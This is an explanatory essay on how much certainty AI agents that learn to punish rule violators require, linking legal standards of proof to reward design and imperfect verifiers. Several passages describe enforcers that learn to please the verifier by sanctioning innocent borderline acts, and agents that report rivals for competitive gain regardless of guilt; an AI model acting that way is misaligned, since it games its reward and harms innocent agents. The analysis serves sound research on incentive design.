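# Standards of proof for AI agents that learn to punish rule violations

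## Sanctions, doubtful evidence and legal standards of proof

A standard of proof is the level of certainty a decision-maker must reach before acting against someone accused of breaking a rule. Judges and juries work under such standards, and the question of how much certainty to require now also arises for AI agents. Developers train or prompt some agents to punish others for breaking a rule, and the evidence these agents receive is often ambiguous and sometimes false. A *learned enforcer* is an AI agent whose decisions to punish others come from training or from a language model rather than a fixed rule. Its standard of proof is the probability of a violation that it requires before it punishes.

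In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built a simulated fishery in which this decision comes up every round. Language-model agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish. Each round, every agent chooses a catch between 0 and 100, sees what the others caught in the previous round, and may report any of them. A report can get its target banned, and a banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The first norm on the list requires agents to fish in ways that keep the fish population healthy for the long term.

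Suppose twelve agents share the lake and one takes 60 fish in the first round. Under the simulation's growth formula, the stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full, by 225 fish a round, so an equal share of the largest sustainable catch is about 19 fish, roughly a third of what this agent took. But a full lake does not regrow, and fishing it down a little at the start does no lasting harm. If all twelve agents took 60 once, the lake would still hold more than 2,400 fish after regrowth. If they took 60 every round, the fishery would collapse in the sixth. A neighbour that sees one catch of 60 has to decide whether to report it without knowing what the agent intends to do next.

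The catch is a *violation signal*, an observation that makes a violation more or less likely. Nobody doubts that the catch happened, but it is unclear whether the norm covers it. In other cases, the norm is clear but the facts are uncertain. Ye and Steinhardt also simulated a social network where agents advertise products under a norm against misrepresenting them. Suppose one agent posts that its blanket halves heating bills. The norm covers this claim if it is false, but the rivals' prompts contain no facts about the blanket.

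An enforcer that is 90% sure an act took place, and 70% sure that such an act would break the rule, is only 63% sure of a violation. In *Trial by Mathematics*, a critique of probability in the courtroom, Tribe (1971) pointed out how easily people leave out half of this calculation. Two advocates of Bayesian methods had computed a probability of 0.997 from a palm print on the knife used in a killing and presented it as the probability of guilt. It was at most the probability that the defendant had used the knife to kill. Murder also requires intent, and a palm print is not evidence of intent. A classifier that detects large catches has the same limit, since its score is evidence about the size of the catch, not about what the norm means.

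### Sanctions among learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's actions change what the others see and the rewards they receive. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this situation as a partially observable Markov game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a function that gives each player its own partial view of the state, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and all players' actions. A player's policy maps its partial view to probabilities over its actions. An enforcer sees only its own partial view, so it may have to infer whether another player broke a rule.

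A *sanction* is an act that penalizes an agent because someone believes the agent broke a rule. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), sanctions are public events in which one agent shows disapproval of another, such as honking at another car or leaving a one-star review. The recipient typically experiences the event as punishment in the reinforcement-learning sense.

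Sanctions differ from what researchers on normative systems call regimentation, which makes the forbidden state impossible to reach. Closing a road is regimentation, whereas fining drivers for traffic violations is sanctioning. Unlike regimentation, a sanction depends on a belief about what an agent did, and that belief can be wrong. Some environments have no authority that could close roads or levy fines. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* deals with that case, in which the compliant agents have to sanction violators together.

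A *wrongful sanction* (a false positive) falls on an agent that broke no rule, and a *missed violation* (a false negative) goes unpunished. With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof reduces wrongful sanctions but increases missed violations, a tradeoff courts have long faced.

### The legal standards

A court must decide a case even when the evidence is thin or contradictory. To do so, it applies the burden of proof, which *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes as the set of rules that determine which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. Lawyers split the burden in two. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, describes the production burden as the amount of evidence that a party must present to avoid losing by default. The persuasion burden, which includes the standard of proof, concerns how convincing the evidence must be for that party to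 win.

American law has three main standards of proof. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show a *preponderance of the evidence*, which most courts read as "more likely than not". In criminal cases the prosecution needs *proof beyond a reasonable doubt*. *Clear and convincing evidence* lies between the two, and courts sometimes require it in serious civil matters such as committing a person to a hospital against their will. The same evidence can pass one standard and fail another. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and the victims' families later won a civil suit against him over the same killings.

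Courts do not assign numbers to the two higher standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), judges have paraphrased proof beyond a reasonable doubt as "moral certainty" or "abiding conviction", and have added that it falls short of absolute certainty. One American court warned in 1988 that attempts to define it only "muddy the water". Scholars who analyse trials with probability theory suggest a probability of about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence and something like 0.95 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

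Judges justify the difference between civil and criminal standards of proof by comparing how serious the possible errors are. In passages that Kaplow collects, Justice Harlan wrote in 1970 that in a private suit over money, an erroneous verdict for one side is generally no more serious than one for the other, but that in a criminal case, convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one. *Blackstone's ratio* quantifies how much worse by holding that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Other writers have preferred other figures, and the right one remains in dispute.

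### A threshold from the costs of error

Harlan's comparison turns into a threshold with a few lines of algebra. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful sanction and *M* the cost of a missed violation. Let *p* be the *posterior*, the probability of a violation after the enforcer has taken the evidence into account. A sanction is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pM*. Sanctioning is the cheaper course when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which rearranges to

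*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful sanction and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the preponderance standard. If a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula also gives the ratio implied by a chosen threshold. Someone who requires a posterior of 0.95 treats a wrongful sanction as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, and someone who requires 0.8 treats it as 4 times as bad.

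The threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *M*, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Kaplow uses this against the common argument that criminal trials need a high standard because the stakes are high, since letting a murderer go is a high-stakes error too. The threshold can also fall below one half. If a missed violation does three times as much harm as a wrongful sanction, the threshold is 0.25, and an enforcer that follows the rule will punish agents that are probably innocent. This sounds monstrous in a courtroom, but similar reasoning is ordinary in medicine. Kaplow notes that it would be absurd to set the probability of disease required for surgery or chemotherapy at 50% in every case. A sensible doctor weighs the treatment's benefit to people who have the disease against its harm to people who don't.

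*W* and *M* need exact definitions because correct decisions also have value. Tribe sets out a model by two legal scholars, John Kaplan and Alan Cullison, that scores all four outcomes of a trial. In his example, convicting a guilty person has a utility of 1, acquitting an innocent person 2/3, acquitting a guilty person 1/2 and convicting an innocent person 0. *W* is the loss from convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting them, which is 2/3. *M* is the loss from acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting them, which is 1/2. The threshold is therefore 4/7, or about 0.57. Many readers will find that far too low for a criminal conviction, as Tribe expected, but it follows from utilities under which a wrongful acquittal is nearly as bad as a wrongful conviction.

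The result also depends on whose utilities go into the formula. If they are the enforcer's own, *W*/(*W* + *M*) is its *break-even posterior*, the probability at which sanctioning and not sanctioning have the same expected payoff for it. A learned enforcer's rewards are not guaranteed to match the utilities that its designers, or the agents it polices, would assign.

### One detector, worked through

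Suppose that 20% of the acts a detector checks are violations (the *base rate*), and that it flags 90% of violations and 5% of innocent acts. Out of 1,000 acts, it flags 180 of the 200 violations and 40 of the 800 innocent acts. So 180 of the 220 flags are correct, and the posterior probability that a flagged act is a violation is 180/220, or 0.82.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

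posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when there is a violation divided by how often it appears when there is none, which here is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 1/4, so the posterior odds are 18 × 1/4 = 4.5 to 1, which again is a probability of 0.82. This is enough for preponderance, but an enforcer that counts a wrongful sanction as ten times worse than a missed violation needs odds of 10 to 1.

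A flag from this detector can mean very different things, depending on how common violations are:

| Base rate | Posterior after a flag | Above 0.5? | Above 0.91 (10 to 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | no | no |
| 5% | 0.49 | no | no |
| 20% | 0.82 | yes | no |
| 50% | 0.95 | yes | yes |

A detector that flags 5% of innocent acts may be wrong in far more than 5% of its flags. Lawyers call confusing these two rates the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a blood test that matches 5% of people who are not the source of a stain. If the prior probability that the defendant is the source is 1%, a match raises it only to about 17%, even if the test never misses the true source.

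In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction partly over this mistake. The prosecutor had told the jury that only one couple in twelve million would fit the witnesses' description, and that the defendants therefore had a one in twelve million chance of being innocent. Tribe illustrates the court's answer with a population of twenty-four million couples, in which two would be expected to fit, so a couple that fits has about an even chance of being innocent. The one-in-twelve-million figure was also worthless, because the prosecutor had made up the component probabilities and multiplied them as if having a beard and having a moustache were independent.

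The base rate is the share of violations among the acts that somebody judges, not among all acts, and suspicion usually decides which acts get judged. Tribe noticed that the police rarely charge a person whose palm print fails to match, so a juror who assumes the police had a reason to charge the defendant, and then adds the palm print, counts the print twice. An enforcer can make the same error. If it judges only acts that the detector has already flagged, 82% of those acts are violations. Applying the likelihood ratio of 18 to that figure would count the same flag again and raise the probability of a violation to 0.99.

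The example also shows why the 10-to-1 threshold of 0.91 is not the same as Blackstone's ratio of ten missed violations for each wrongful sanction. Under the preponderance standard, an enforcer sanctions all 220 flagged acts, 40 of them wrongly, and misses 20 violations. Under the 0.91 threshold, it sanctions nobody and misses all 200 violations. Neither result matches Blackstone's ratio. The actual ratio depends on how the posteriors are distributed across cases, and a single coarse detector gives only two posteriors, 0.82 after a flag and 0.03 without one.

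Each enforcer is still right given how it weighs the two errors. If a missed violation counts as a loss of one unit and a wrongful sanction as a loss of ten, acting on the flags loses 420 units and doing nothing loses 200. If both errors count as one unit each, acting on the flags loses 60 units and doing nothing still loses 200. An enforcer that can wait for more evidence can also use a sequential test instead of deciding on a single flag.

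### Three readings of the presumption of innocence

Criminal courts pair a high standard of proof with a presumption of innocence. Engineers can build that presumption into an AI enforcer in more than one way, and the method they choose can reverse the verdict.

An enforcer can start from a low probability that an agent broke a rule, say 1%, whatever the real base rate, and then update on the evidence. The detector's flag raises that probability only to 0.15, so the enforcer does not sanction even under the preponderance standard. Tribe calculated how far such a fiction can distort the result. If the evidence is a thousand times more likely when the accused committed the act, starting from even odds gives a probability of guilt above 0.999. Starting from the fiction that the accused is a random member of the American population, which was then about 200 million people, the same evidence gives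 a probability below 1 in 200,000.

A low starting probability also makes the standard of proof stricter than anyone chose. With a starting probability of 1%, a nominal preponderance rule is met only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99. If the true base rate is 20%, evidence of that strength gives a posterior probability of 0.96.

Another reading makes inaction the default. The enforcer uses an honest estimate of the base rate and does nothing unless the posterior passes the threshold, so gaps in the evidence count in the accused agent's favour. Courts do something close to this when they acquit because the prosecution has fallen short. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* stresses that an AI system would have to recognise when a matter is "unproven", and that forcing a decision from insufficient evidence would undermine procedural justice. Ye and Steinhardt made a similar choice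 for their *verifier*, the process that decides, rightly or wrongly, whether an act counts as a violation. Their verifier is a language model that scores an agent's conduct 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain and 1 for a clear violation, and in their evaluations they counted only a 1 as a violation. They left the model to determine how sure it must be before calling a violation "clear", much as courts leave reasonable doubt to the jury.

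A default of inaction still needs some rule about what counts as evidence. The philosopher L. J. Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. A spectator picked at random more probably than not got in without paying, yet few people would hold one liable on that figure alone. Similarly, on a platform where 60% of agents break some rule, a learned enforcer with a threshold of 0.5 could sanction every agent without examining what any of them did. Running the detector once would bring many of them below the threshold, since the probability of a violation is only 0.14 when the detector doesn't flag the act. Requiring evidence about the particular act before the threshold applies, as the production burden does in court, prevents these blanket sanctions. Philosophers dispute whether the requirement has a principled basis, because even an eyewitness description puts the accused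 in a class with everybody else who fits it. Even if it has none, an enforcer that can easily examine the act has a strong practical reason to do so first.

Statisticians would more naturally treat innocence as a null hypothesis, an assumption rejected only when the data would be rare if it were true. The enforcer fixes the share of innocent acts it is willing to sanction, for instance 5%, and sanctions whenever the evidence is at least that unusual for an innocent act, whatever the base rate. The detector flags 5% of innocent acts, so a flag exactly meets this threshold.

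*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, contains a guarantee of this type. It caps the probability that an honest or malfunctioning agent receives a sanction at or above a given level of severity. The cap is based on an informal argument, not a proof. Violations have to accumulate within a window of 50 rounds, so passing errors seldom lead to severe sanctions, and the protocol sends malfunctioning agents to quarantine, which limits their influence without counting towards escalating punishment. Quarantine is a sanction in the sense used here if an agent is isolated because someone suspects it of breaking a rule, whatever the protocol calls the measure, but not if the agent is isolated because it is malfunctioning.

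The table below compares the readings on the same evidence. It adds a weaker signal that appears in 60% of violations and 20% of innocent acts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The first two rows use a threshold of 0.5, and the last row uses a 5% test.

| Reading | Detector flag, base rate 20% | Detector flag, base rate 1% | Weak signal, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting probability (1%) | no sanction (0.15) | no sanction (0.15) | no sanction (0.03) |
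| Inaction as default | sanction (0.82) | no sanction (0.15) | sanction (0.75) |
| Innocence as null hypothesis | sanction | sanction | no sanction |

No two rows are the same. The middle column shows that a low false positive rate may not be sufficient protection. With a base rate of 1%, the statistical test leads to a sanction on every flag, and about 85% of those sanctions are wrongful. But the test gives every innocent agent the same protection, however many violators surround it. An honest agent on a platform full of cheats might reasonably prefer that to a posterior that rises with its neighbours' violations.

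Making inaction the default fits the cost rule best, because it separates the estimate of what happened from the judgement of how bad each error is. It is also closest to Tribe's account of the presumption of innocence, which holds "not as a factual judgment, but as a normative one". In his view, people may privately suspect that most defendants are guilty but must still treat each one as innocent until they have weighed everything the defendant has to offer.

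### Tribe's objection to numerical standards

Tribe wrote against a growing enthusiasm for mathematics at trial, and his main objection to a numerical standard of proof applies even when the calculations are correct. A jury that convicts at a 0.95 probability of guilt tells the defendant that it sees a one in twenty chance he is innocent and would rather risk punishing an innocent person than demand better proof. Tribe granted that every system convicts some innocent people, but he distinguished making such errors while trying to avoid them all from instructing juries to aim for a set rate of them. Demanding as much certainty as people can reach expresses respect for the accused, even though everybody knows that complete certainty is impossible.

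He also had more technical complaints. Evidence that is easy to measure tends to crowd out evidence that is not, so a trial with half its evidence in numbers may go wrong more often than a trial with none. *W* may also depend on *p*. Convicting an innocent person on a 4/7 probability of guilt is arguably a worse wrong than convicting one who seemed almost certainly guilty, because in the first case the court took the risk knowingly. If *W* does depend on *p*, the simple inequality can become quadratic, and there may be no single threshold above which sanctioning is always right.

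Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, replied that keeping quantitative methods out of court does not prevent error, because it leaves the verdict to unaided intuition, with the biases that psychologists had been documenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a threshold need not be mechanical, since it can vary with what is at stake in each case, and that numbers can help in designing the system even if jurors never hear them. Tribe himself was more hopeful about using numbers for design. He described a rulemaker who works out what share of the innocent would be convicted for each share of the guilty, and then picks a point, such as convicting 80% of the guilty and 1.2% of the innocent. A developer makes the same kind of choice when setting a classifier's operating point.

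Tribe's objection to stating a threshold is much weaker for learned enforcers. He allowed that if courts really did punish despite a measured doubt, making them admit it "might have great value", since it could create pressure for reform. He argued for reticence on the grounds that courts do not do this, but software that bans an agent on a score of 0.93 does. If the threshold were left unstated, it would still exist in the code or, where a language model gives the verdict, somewhere in the model's behaviour, where it is harder to find.

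The complaint that measurable things crowd out the rest applies equally to AI agents. A detector's score may cover only the doubt about what happened, and an enforcer that compares such a score with a threshold of 0.91 implicitly assumes that the rule's meaning is certain. Tribe also faulted the Kaplan–Cullison model for leaving out how a standard of proof changes the number of offences and the fear of false conviction. Kaplow later argued that these effects make the posterior probability the wrong target altogether.

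Tribe's last worry was about who sets the threshold. A juror who would hate to learn that the real culprit is still at large has a motive both to read the evidence as proof of guilt and to require less of it. Tribe therefore wanted lawmakers to set the standard for the whole system, without involving the people who judge individual cases. A learned enforcer whose threshold comes from its own reward both sets the standard and judges individual cases.

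## The threshold set by a reward for punishing verified violators

An agent that punishes another usually gives up some reward, while most of the benefit goes to other agents. Developers can make up for this by adding a reward for punishing violators. Any such reward implies a standard of proof, even if the developers never considered one.

Suppose an enforcer pays a cost *c* for every sanction and earns a bonus *R* only if the target really broke a rule. At a posterior of *p*, a sanction has an expected payoff of *pR* − *c*, and doing nothing pays zero. Sanctioning is therefore the better choice when

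*p* > *c*/*R*,

so the break-even posterior is *c*/*R*. This is the cost rule *W*/(*W* + *M*) with the enforcer's own stakes filled in, since a wrongful sanction loses it *c* and a missed violation forgoes *R* − *c*.

If an enforcer loses 10 points for each sanction and gains a bonus of 20 when the target is a verified violator, it breaks even at a posterior of 0.5. This threshold is the loss divided by the bonus, so it doesn't account for harm to the target. With a bonus of 100, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the enforcer breaks even when nine in ten of its sanctions are wrongful. A developer might raise the bonus that far just because agents were punishing too rarely.

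Reinforcement learning favours actions that have led to higher reward, so an enforcer with enough training should come to sanction only when the posterior exceeds *c*/*R*. It doesn't have to calculate the posterior or the threshold, and its neural network need not contain anything resembling a probability.

### The berry game

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents with a reward of this kind to study why human societies have so many rules with no obvious purpose. Their simulation shows how agents learn to punish from points alone.

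The agents forage for berries in a small two-dimensional world. Each population has 12 learners, and 8 of them, drawn at random, play in each episode of 1,000 time steps. Every agent has its own neural network, sees only its surroundings, and starts out acting at random. A berry is worth 4 points. Berries of one colour are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one poisoned it.

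Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at each other. When a beam hits, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that other agents can see but it can't. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and earns the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Hitting an unmarked agent earns nothing, so the shooter has a net loss of 20.

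Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. With no rules, no berry is taboo and punishing is never rewarded. Under the "important rule", the poisonous berry is taboo. Under the "silly rule", a harmless berry is taboo as well, and eating it leads to the same mark and penalty.

With *c* = 20 and *R* = 35, the break-even posterior is 20/35, or 0.57, slightly stricter than preponderance of the evidence. Köster and colleagues explain that agents lose many points for punishing so that punishment isn't "overincentivized", a choice that in effect sets a standard of proof. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because an agent that stops to aim loses time for eating. If it misses two berries, worth 8 points, with each shot, the break-even posterior rises to 28/35, or 0.80.

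With these payoffs, a designer can't get a strict standard just by reducing the bonus. Cutting *R* to 22 would put the threshold at 0.91, but a correct sanction would then earn only 2 points, less than one berry. An agent that missed a berry while aiming would end up worse off even if it punished a certain violator. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would keep the threshold at 0.91 and make a correct sanction worth 20 points. But each mistake would then lose the agent 200 points, and agents that start by firing at random could learn to stop using the beam before they discovered that it can earn points.

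The bonus in the berry game equals the target's loss. If a designer kept the two equal and doubled the penalty to 70, the break-even posterior would fall to 20/70, or 0.29. The heavier penalty would therefore require weaker proof, whereas courts require stronger proof in criminal cases, where penalties are generally heavier, than in civil ones.

### The group's side of the ledger

The enforcer's threshold may not be the best one for the group. A correct sanction gives the enforcer 15 points and takes 35 from the target, so the group loses 20. A wrongful sanction takes 20 points from the enforcer and 35 from the target, so the group loses 55. Counting only these immediate effects, the group would be better off if nobody ever sanctioned anyone.

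Punishment can pay for the group only through its later effects, when agents stop eating poison. Suppose that each correct sanction eventually brings the group a benefit of *B* points and a wrongful one brings none. The group then gains from a sanction when *pB* exceeds 20*p* + 55(1 − *p*), which means when

*p* > 55/(*B* + 35).

The group's threshold matches the enforcer's threshold of 0.57 only if *B* is about 61 points, roughly what agents lose by eating 20 berries while poisoned. If *B* is 40, the group needs a posterior of 0.73, and the reward encourages some sanctions that are bad for the group in expectation. If *B* is 100, the group's threshold is 0.41 and the enforcer is too cautious. A designer who wants the reward to serve the group has to estimate *B*, which probably changes during training, because a sanction that teaches an agent to avoid poison is worth much more early on than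 once everyone avoids it.

### What the agents learned

Wrongful sanctions fell first. At the start of training, agents fired roughly at random and often hit unmarked targets, and when they did, both shooter and target lost points. They soon did this less, which raised the group's total reward. The decline was fastest with no rules, where no shot ever earns a reward.

In the conditions with one or two taboos, agents then became better at hitting marked targets, and sanctions on actual violators rose. Agents began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, which left fewer violators to punish. The time agents spent poisoned never fell in the condition without rules, but it quickly dropped below that level in both taboo conditions. After the initial learning, groups with taboos also earned more reward than those without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

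Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each taboo condition and compared total rewards over ten successive periods of training. The groups with the pointless extra taboo had a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the results for the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. They attribute this to practice, since two taboos produce more violations and so give agents more chances to learn how to chase and hit a marked agent, a skill that works for any rule. Once enforcement is reliable, agents learn faster which berries to avoid.

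An earlier version of the study, from 2020, reported that some populations with a single taboo went back to punishing indiscriminately after they had learned to punish only marked agents. The main text of the 2022 paper does not include this result. Firing at every agent in reach earns an average per shot of 35 points times the share that are marked, minus 20, which is positive only if more than 57% are marked. Unless marks were that common, the relapse was a failure of learning rather than a response to the reward. Agents in a group that obeys its only taboo may have relapsed because they saw few marks and so got little practice in telling marked targets from unmarked ones. A second taboo would keep more marks in view, which fits the earlier version's finding that the extra taboo made learned punishment more stable.

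Such a relapse matters for anyone relying on the break-even formula. The formula gives the threshold that the reward favours, but a trained agent's threshold may be higher or lower. Testing the agent is therefore necessary to find out how much proof it requires before it punishes.

Köster and colleagues tested individual agents by taking copies from 20 points in training, placing each in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent, and measuring how quickly it ate the berry or fired at the marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to fire at a marked agent. These tests measured how readily agents punish violators, but they provide little evidence of how well agents spare the innocent, because none included an unmarked agent.

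The marks in the berry game were also always accurate. The same mark shows agents that a violation occurred and determines whether they earn the bonus. An agent that sees its target clearly has a posterior close to 0 or 1, so it would behave the same way whether the break-even posterior was 0.3 or 0.9. Some doubt about perception and timing remains, since each object takes up a single pixel in an agent's view and another agent may clear the mark before the shot lands. But because the marks are always accurate, the experiment does not test noisy verification, and it does not show that agents settle on a threshold of 0.57.

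Two changes to the game would provide those tests. If some marks were false but the bonus still depended on what the target had eaten, agents would have to weigh doubtful evidence, and a researcher could check whether they stop firing when the chance of a violation drops below 0.57. If agents sometimes received the bonus for hitting an innocent target, a researcher could observe how they respond to an unreliable verifier.

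### A verifier that makes mistakes

Outside a simulation, no verifier has perfect access to the truth. Suppose it confirms a share *s* of sanctions on true violators and a share *f* of sanctions on innocent agents. Suppose also that the enforcer pays a penalty *K* whenever the verifier rejects its sanction, on top of the cost *c*. The verifier then confirms a sanction at posterior *p* with probability

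*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The expected payoff is *qR* − (1 − *q*)*K* − *c*. Setting this to zero shows that sanctioning pays once the confirmation probability *q* reaches

(*c* + *K*)/(*R* + *K*).

Solving for *p* gives the break-even posterior:

*p* = [(*c* + *K*)/(*R* + *K*) − *f*] / (*s* − *f*).

The figures below are calculated from this formula using the berry game's *c* = 20 and *R* = 35. They are not experimental results, and Köster and colleagues did not use an unreliable verifier or a penalty *K*.

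| Share of violations confirmed (*s*) | Share of innocent acts confirmed (*f*) | Break-even posterior, *K* = 0 | Break-even posterior, *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | punishing everyone pays | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.94 | no sanction pays |

A less accurate verifier can raise or lower the threshold. False confirmations lower it, because the enforcer sometimes earns the bonus for punishing an innocent agent. Failures to confirm real violations raise it. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the two effects nearly cancel, and the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.53. A developer who knows only that the verifier is "mostly right" cannot predict whether the standard of proof will rise or fall.

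The formula gives a sensible threshold only when (*c* + *K*)/(*R* + *K*) lies between *f* and *s*. If *f* is higher than this ratio, the enforcer gains by sanctioning even when it is certain that its target is innocent. Without a penalty, this happens when *f* exceeds *c*/*R*, which is 0.57 in the berry game. If *s* is lower than the ratio, the enforcer loses by sanctioning even when it is certain of a violation.

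The enforcer's record would also look better than it is. For sanctions made at the threshold of 0.53, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the verifier confirms 57%, but only 53% of the targets are violators. About one in six of the confirmed sanctions is wrongful, and about one in eight of the rejected ones punished a real violator. A developer who measures wrongful sanctions by counting rejections would miss the wrongful ones that the verifier approved and count some correct ones as wrongful.

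### Choosing the penalty for rejected sanctions

A penalty for rejected sanctions raises the standard of proof without shrinking the bonus. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, a penalty *K* of 20 points raises the break-even posterior from 0.53 to 0.75. A designer who wants the 10-to-1 threshold of 0.91 would need a penalty of about 57 points.

However, once the penalty *K* exceeds 115, punishing is never worthwhile with this verifier. Even an enforcer that is certain of a violation faces a 10% chance of rejection, and the penalty then outweighs the 15 points it expects to gain the other 90% of the time. With a perfect verifier, a penalty of 130 produces a threshold of 0.91. A designer who chose that penalty assuming perfect verification, then deployed a verifier that misses one violation in ten, would leave the enforcer with no incentive to punish anyone.

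Verifiers may well err by missing violations. Ye and Steinhardt compared the language model that judged violations in their simulations with a more expensive judge. The two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents, and the cheaper one tended to flag too few violations in all three simulated environments. If a verifier like that decided bonuses, some correct sanctions would go unrewarded and the enforcer's threshold would rise. In the bottom row of the table, the verifier confirms 60% of violations and 10% of innocent acts. The enforcer then needs to be nearly certain before punishing, even with no penalty, and a penalty of 20 stops all punishment.

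A designer who knows *s* and *f* can instead adjust the rewards to cancel the verifier's errors on average. For *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the enforcer would receive 40 points for a confirmed sanction and lose 10 for a rejected one, besides losing the usual 20 for any sanction. The expected payoff is then 35*p* − 20, exactly as with a perfect verifier, and the threshold returns to 0.57. In general, the reward for a confirmed sanction is *R*(1 − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) and the deduction for a rejected one is *Rf*/(*s* − *f*). Both grow very large as *s* approaches *f*, so a nearly useless verifier would make the enforcer's rewards extremely erratic.

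Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used corrections of this general kind to train language models on reasoning problems. Their verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers and sometimes rejected right ones, and they modelled the two error rates separately. Both corrections they tried improved training. They also used a lightweight appeals mechanism to estimate the rate of wrong rejections during training. For a sanctioning enforcer, appeals against rejected sanctions would similarly help to estimate *s*. Estimating *f* would require appeals by agents who say the verifier wrongly confirmed a sanction against them.

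### Errors that are not random

These calculations assume that the verifier is equally likely to err on every innocent act, which is seldom realistic. Innocent acts close to the limit of the rule, called borderline acts here, probably lead to more false confirmations than plainly allowed acts. Suppose a fifth of innocent acts are borderline, and the verifier confirms 60% of sanctions on those and 10% of sanctions on the rest. The average *f* is still 0.2, which looks safe. But with *K* = 0, an enforcer earns an average of 1 point by sanctioning a borderline act that it knows to be innocent, since 0.6 × 35 − 20 = 1.

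Reinforcement learning would find that point. The reward depends on the verifier's verdict, so training teaches the enforcer to predict what the verifier will confirm, whether or not the verifier is right. With a penalty of 20, the borderline sanction loses 7 points on average, so the enforcer no longer gains by imposing it. The adjusted payments of 40 and −10 work less well because they correct only for the average error rate, and sanctioning a borderline act known to be innocent still breaks even.

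The same problem would arise if the verifier were a classifier trained on past sanctions, as in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, where agents earn a reward for disapproving when their own classifier predicts that the group would disapprove. Agents would then be rewarded for punishing acts that the classifier systematically mistakes for violations.

### Experiments with unreliable verifiers

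No published experiment appears to have varied a verifier's error rates in a reward for sanctioning other agents. Among experiments on sanctions, the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt come closest, because a fallible language model checks reports before anyone is banned. But they did not vary the model's error rates, and reporters earned no bonus for a confirmed report. Agents had a motive to report because of their instructions and because they competed with each other, so an agent could gain from a rival's removal whether or not the rival was guilty. Ye and Steinhardt suggest incentives for more evidence and more robust verifiers for future work.

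Researchers have varied verifier errors when training single language models, with rewards for correct answers and no punishment of others. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write Python programs. The model wrote several programs for each task, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers corrupted the scores at set rates, so that some wrong programs earned the reward and some correct ones did not.

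The outcome depended on the sign of *s* − *f*, where *s* is now the share of correct programs that earn the reward and *f* the share of incorrect ones. Accuracy on new tasks improved with training when correct programs earned the reward more often, and got worse when incorrect programs did. In the accompanying mathematical model, the gap between the average normalized scores of correct and incorrect programs is (*s* − *f*)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Noise shrinks this gap and slows learning, but the model being trained still ends up at full accuracy as long as *s* exceeds *f*.

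This result does not carry over to sanctions. A model that writes programs has to produce one, so training only needs to rank good programs above bad ones. An enforcer can also do nothing, for a payoff of zero, so the absolute rate at which the verifier confirms sanctions matters. The program writer would keep improving both with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6 and with *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1. An enforcer with the berry game's payoffs and no penalty would learn to punish everyone in the first case and give up punishing in the second.

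*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how much verifier error a model can tolerate while learning to write programs. It used unit tests, which automatically check a program's output, and varied the rates of false rejection and false acceptance from 5% to 50%. With both rates at 5%, the best average score during training was 0.892. When the verifier rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the incorrect ones, the best score was 0.896, so the extra rejections did no visible harm. It fell to 0.781 only when both rates were 50%, which made the verdict no better than a coin toss. These runs used a single random seed, so small differences between them may be chance.

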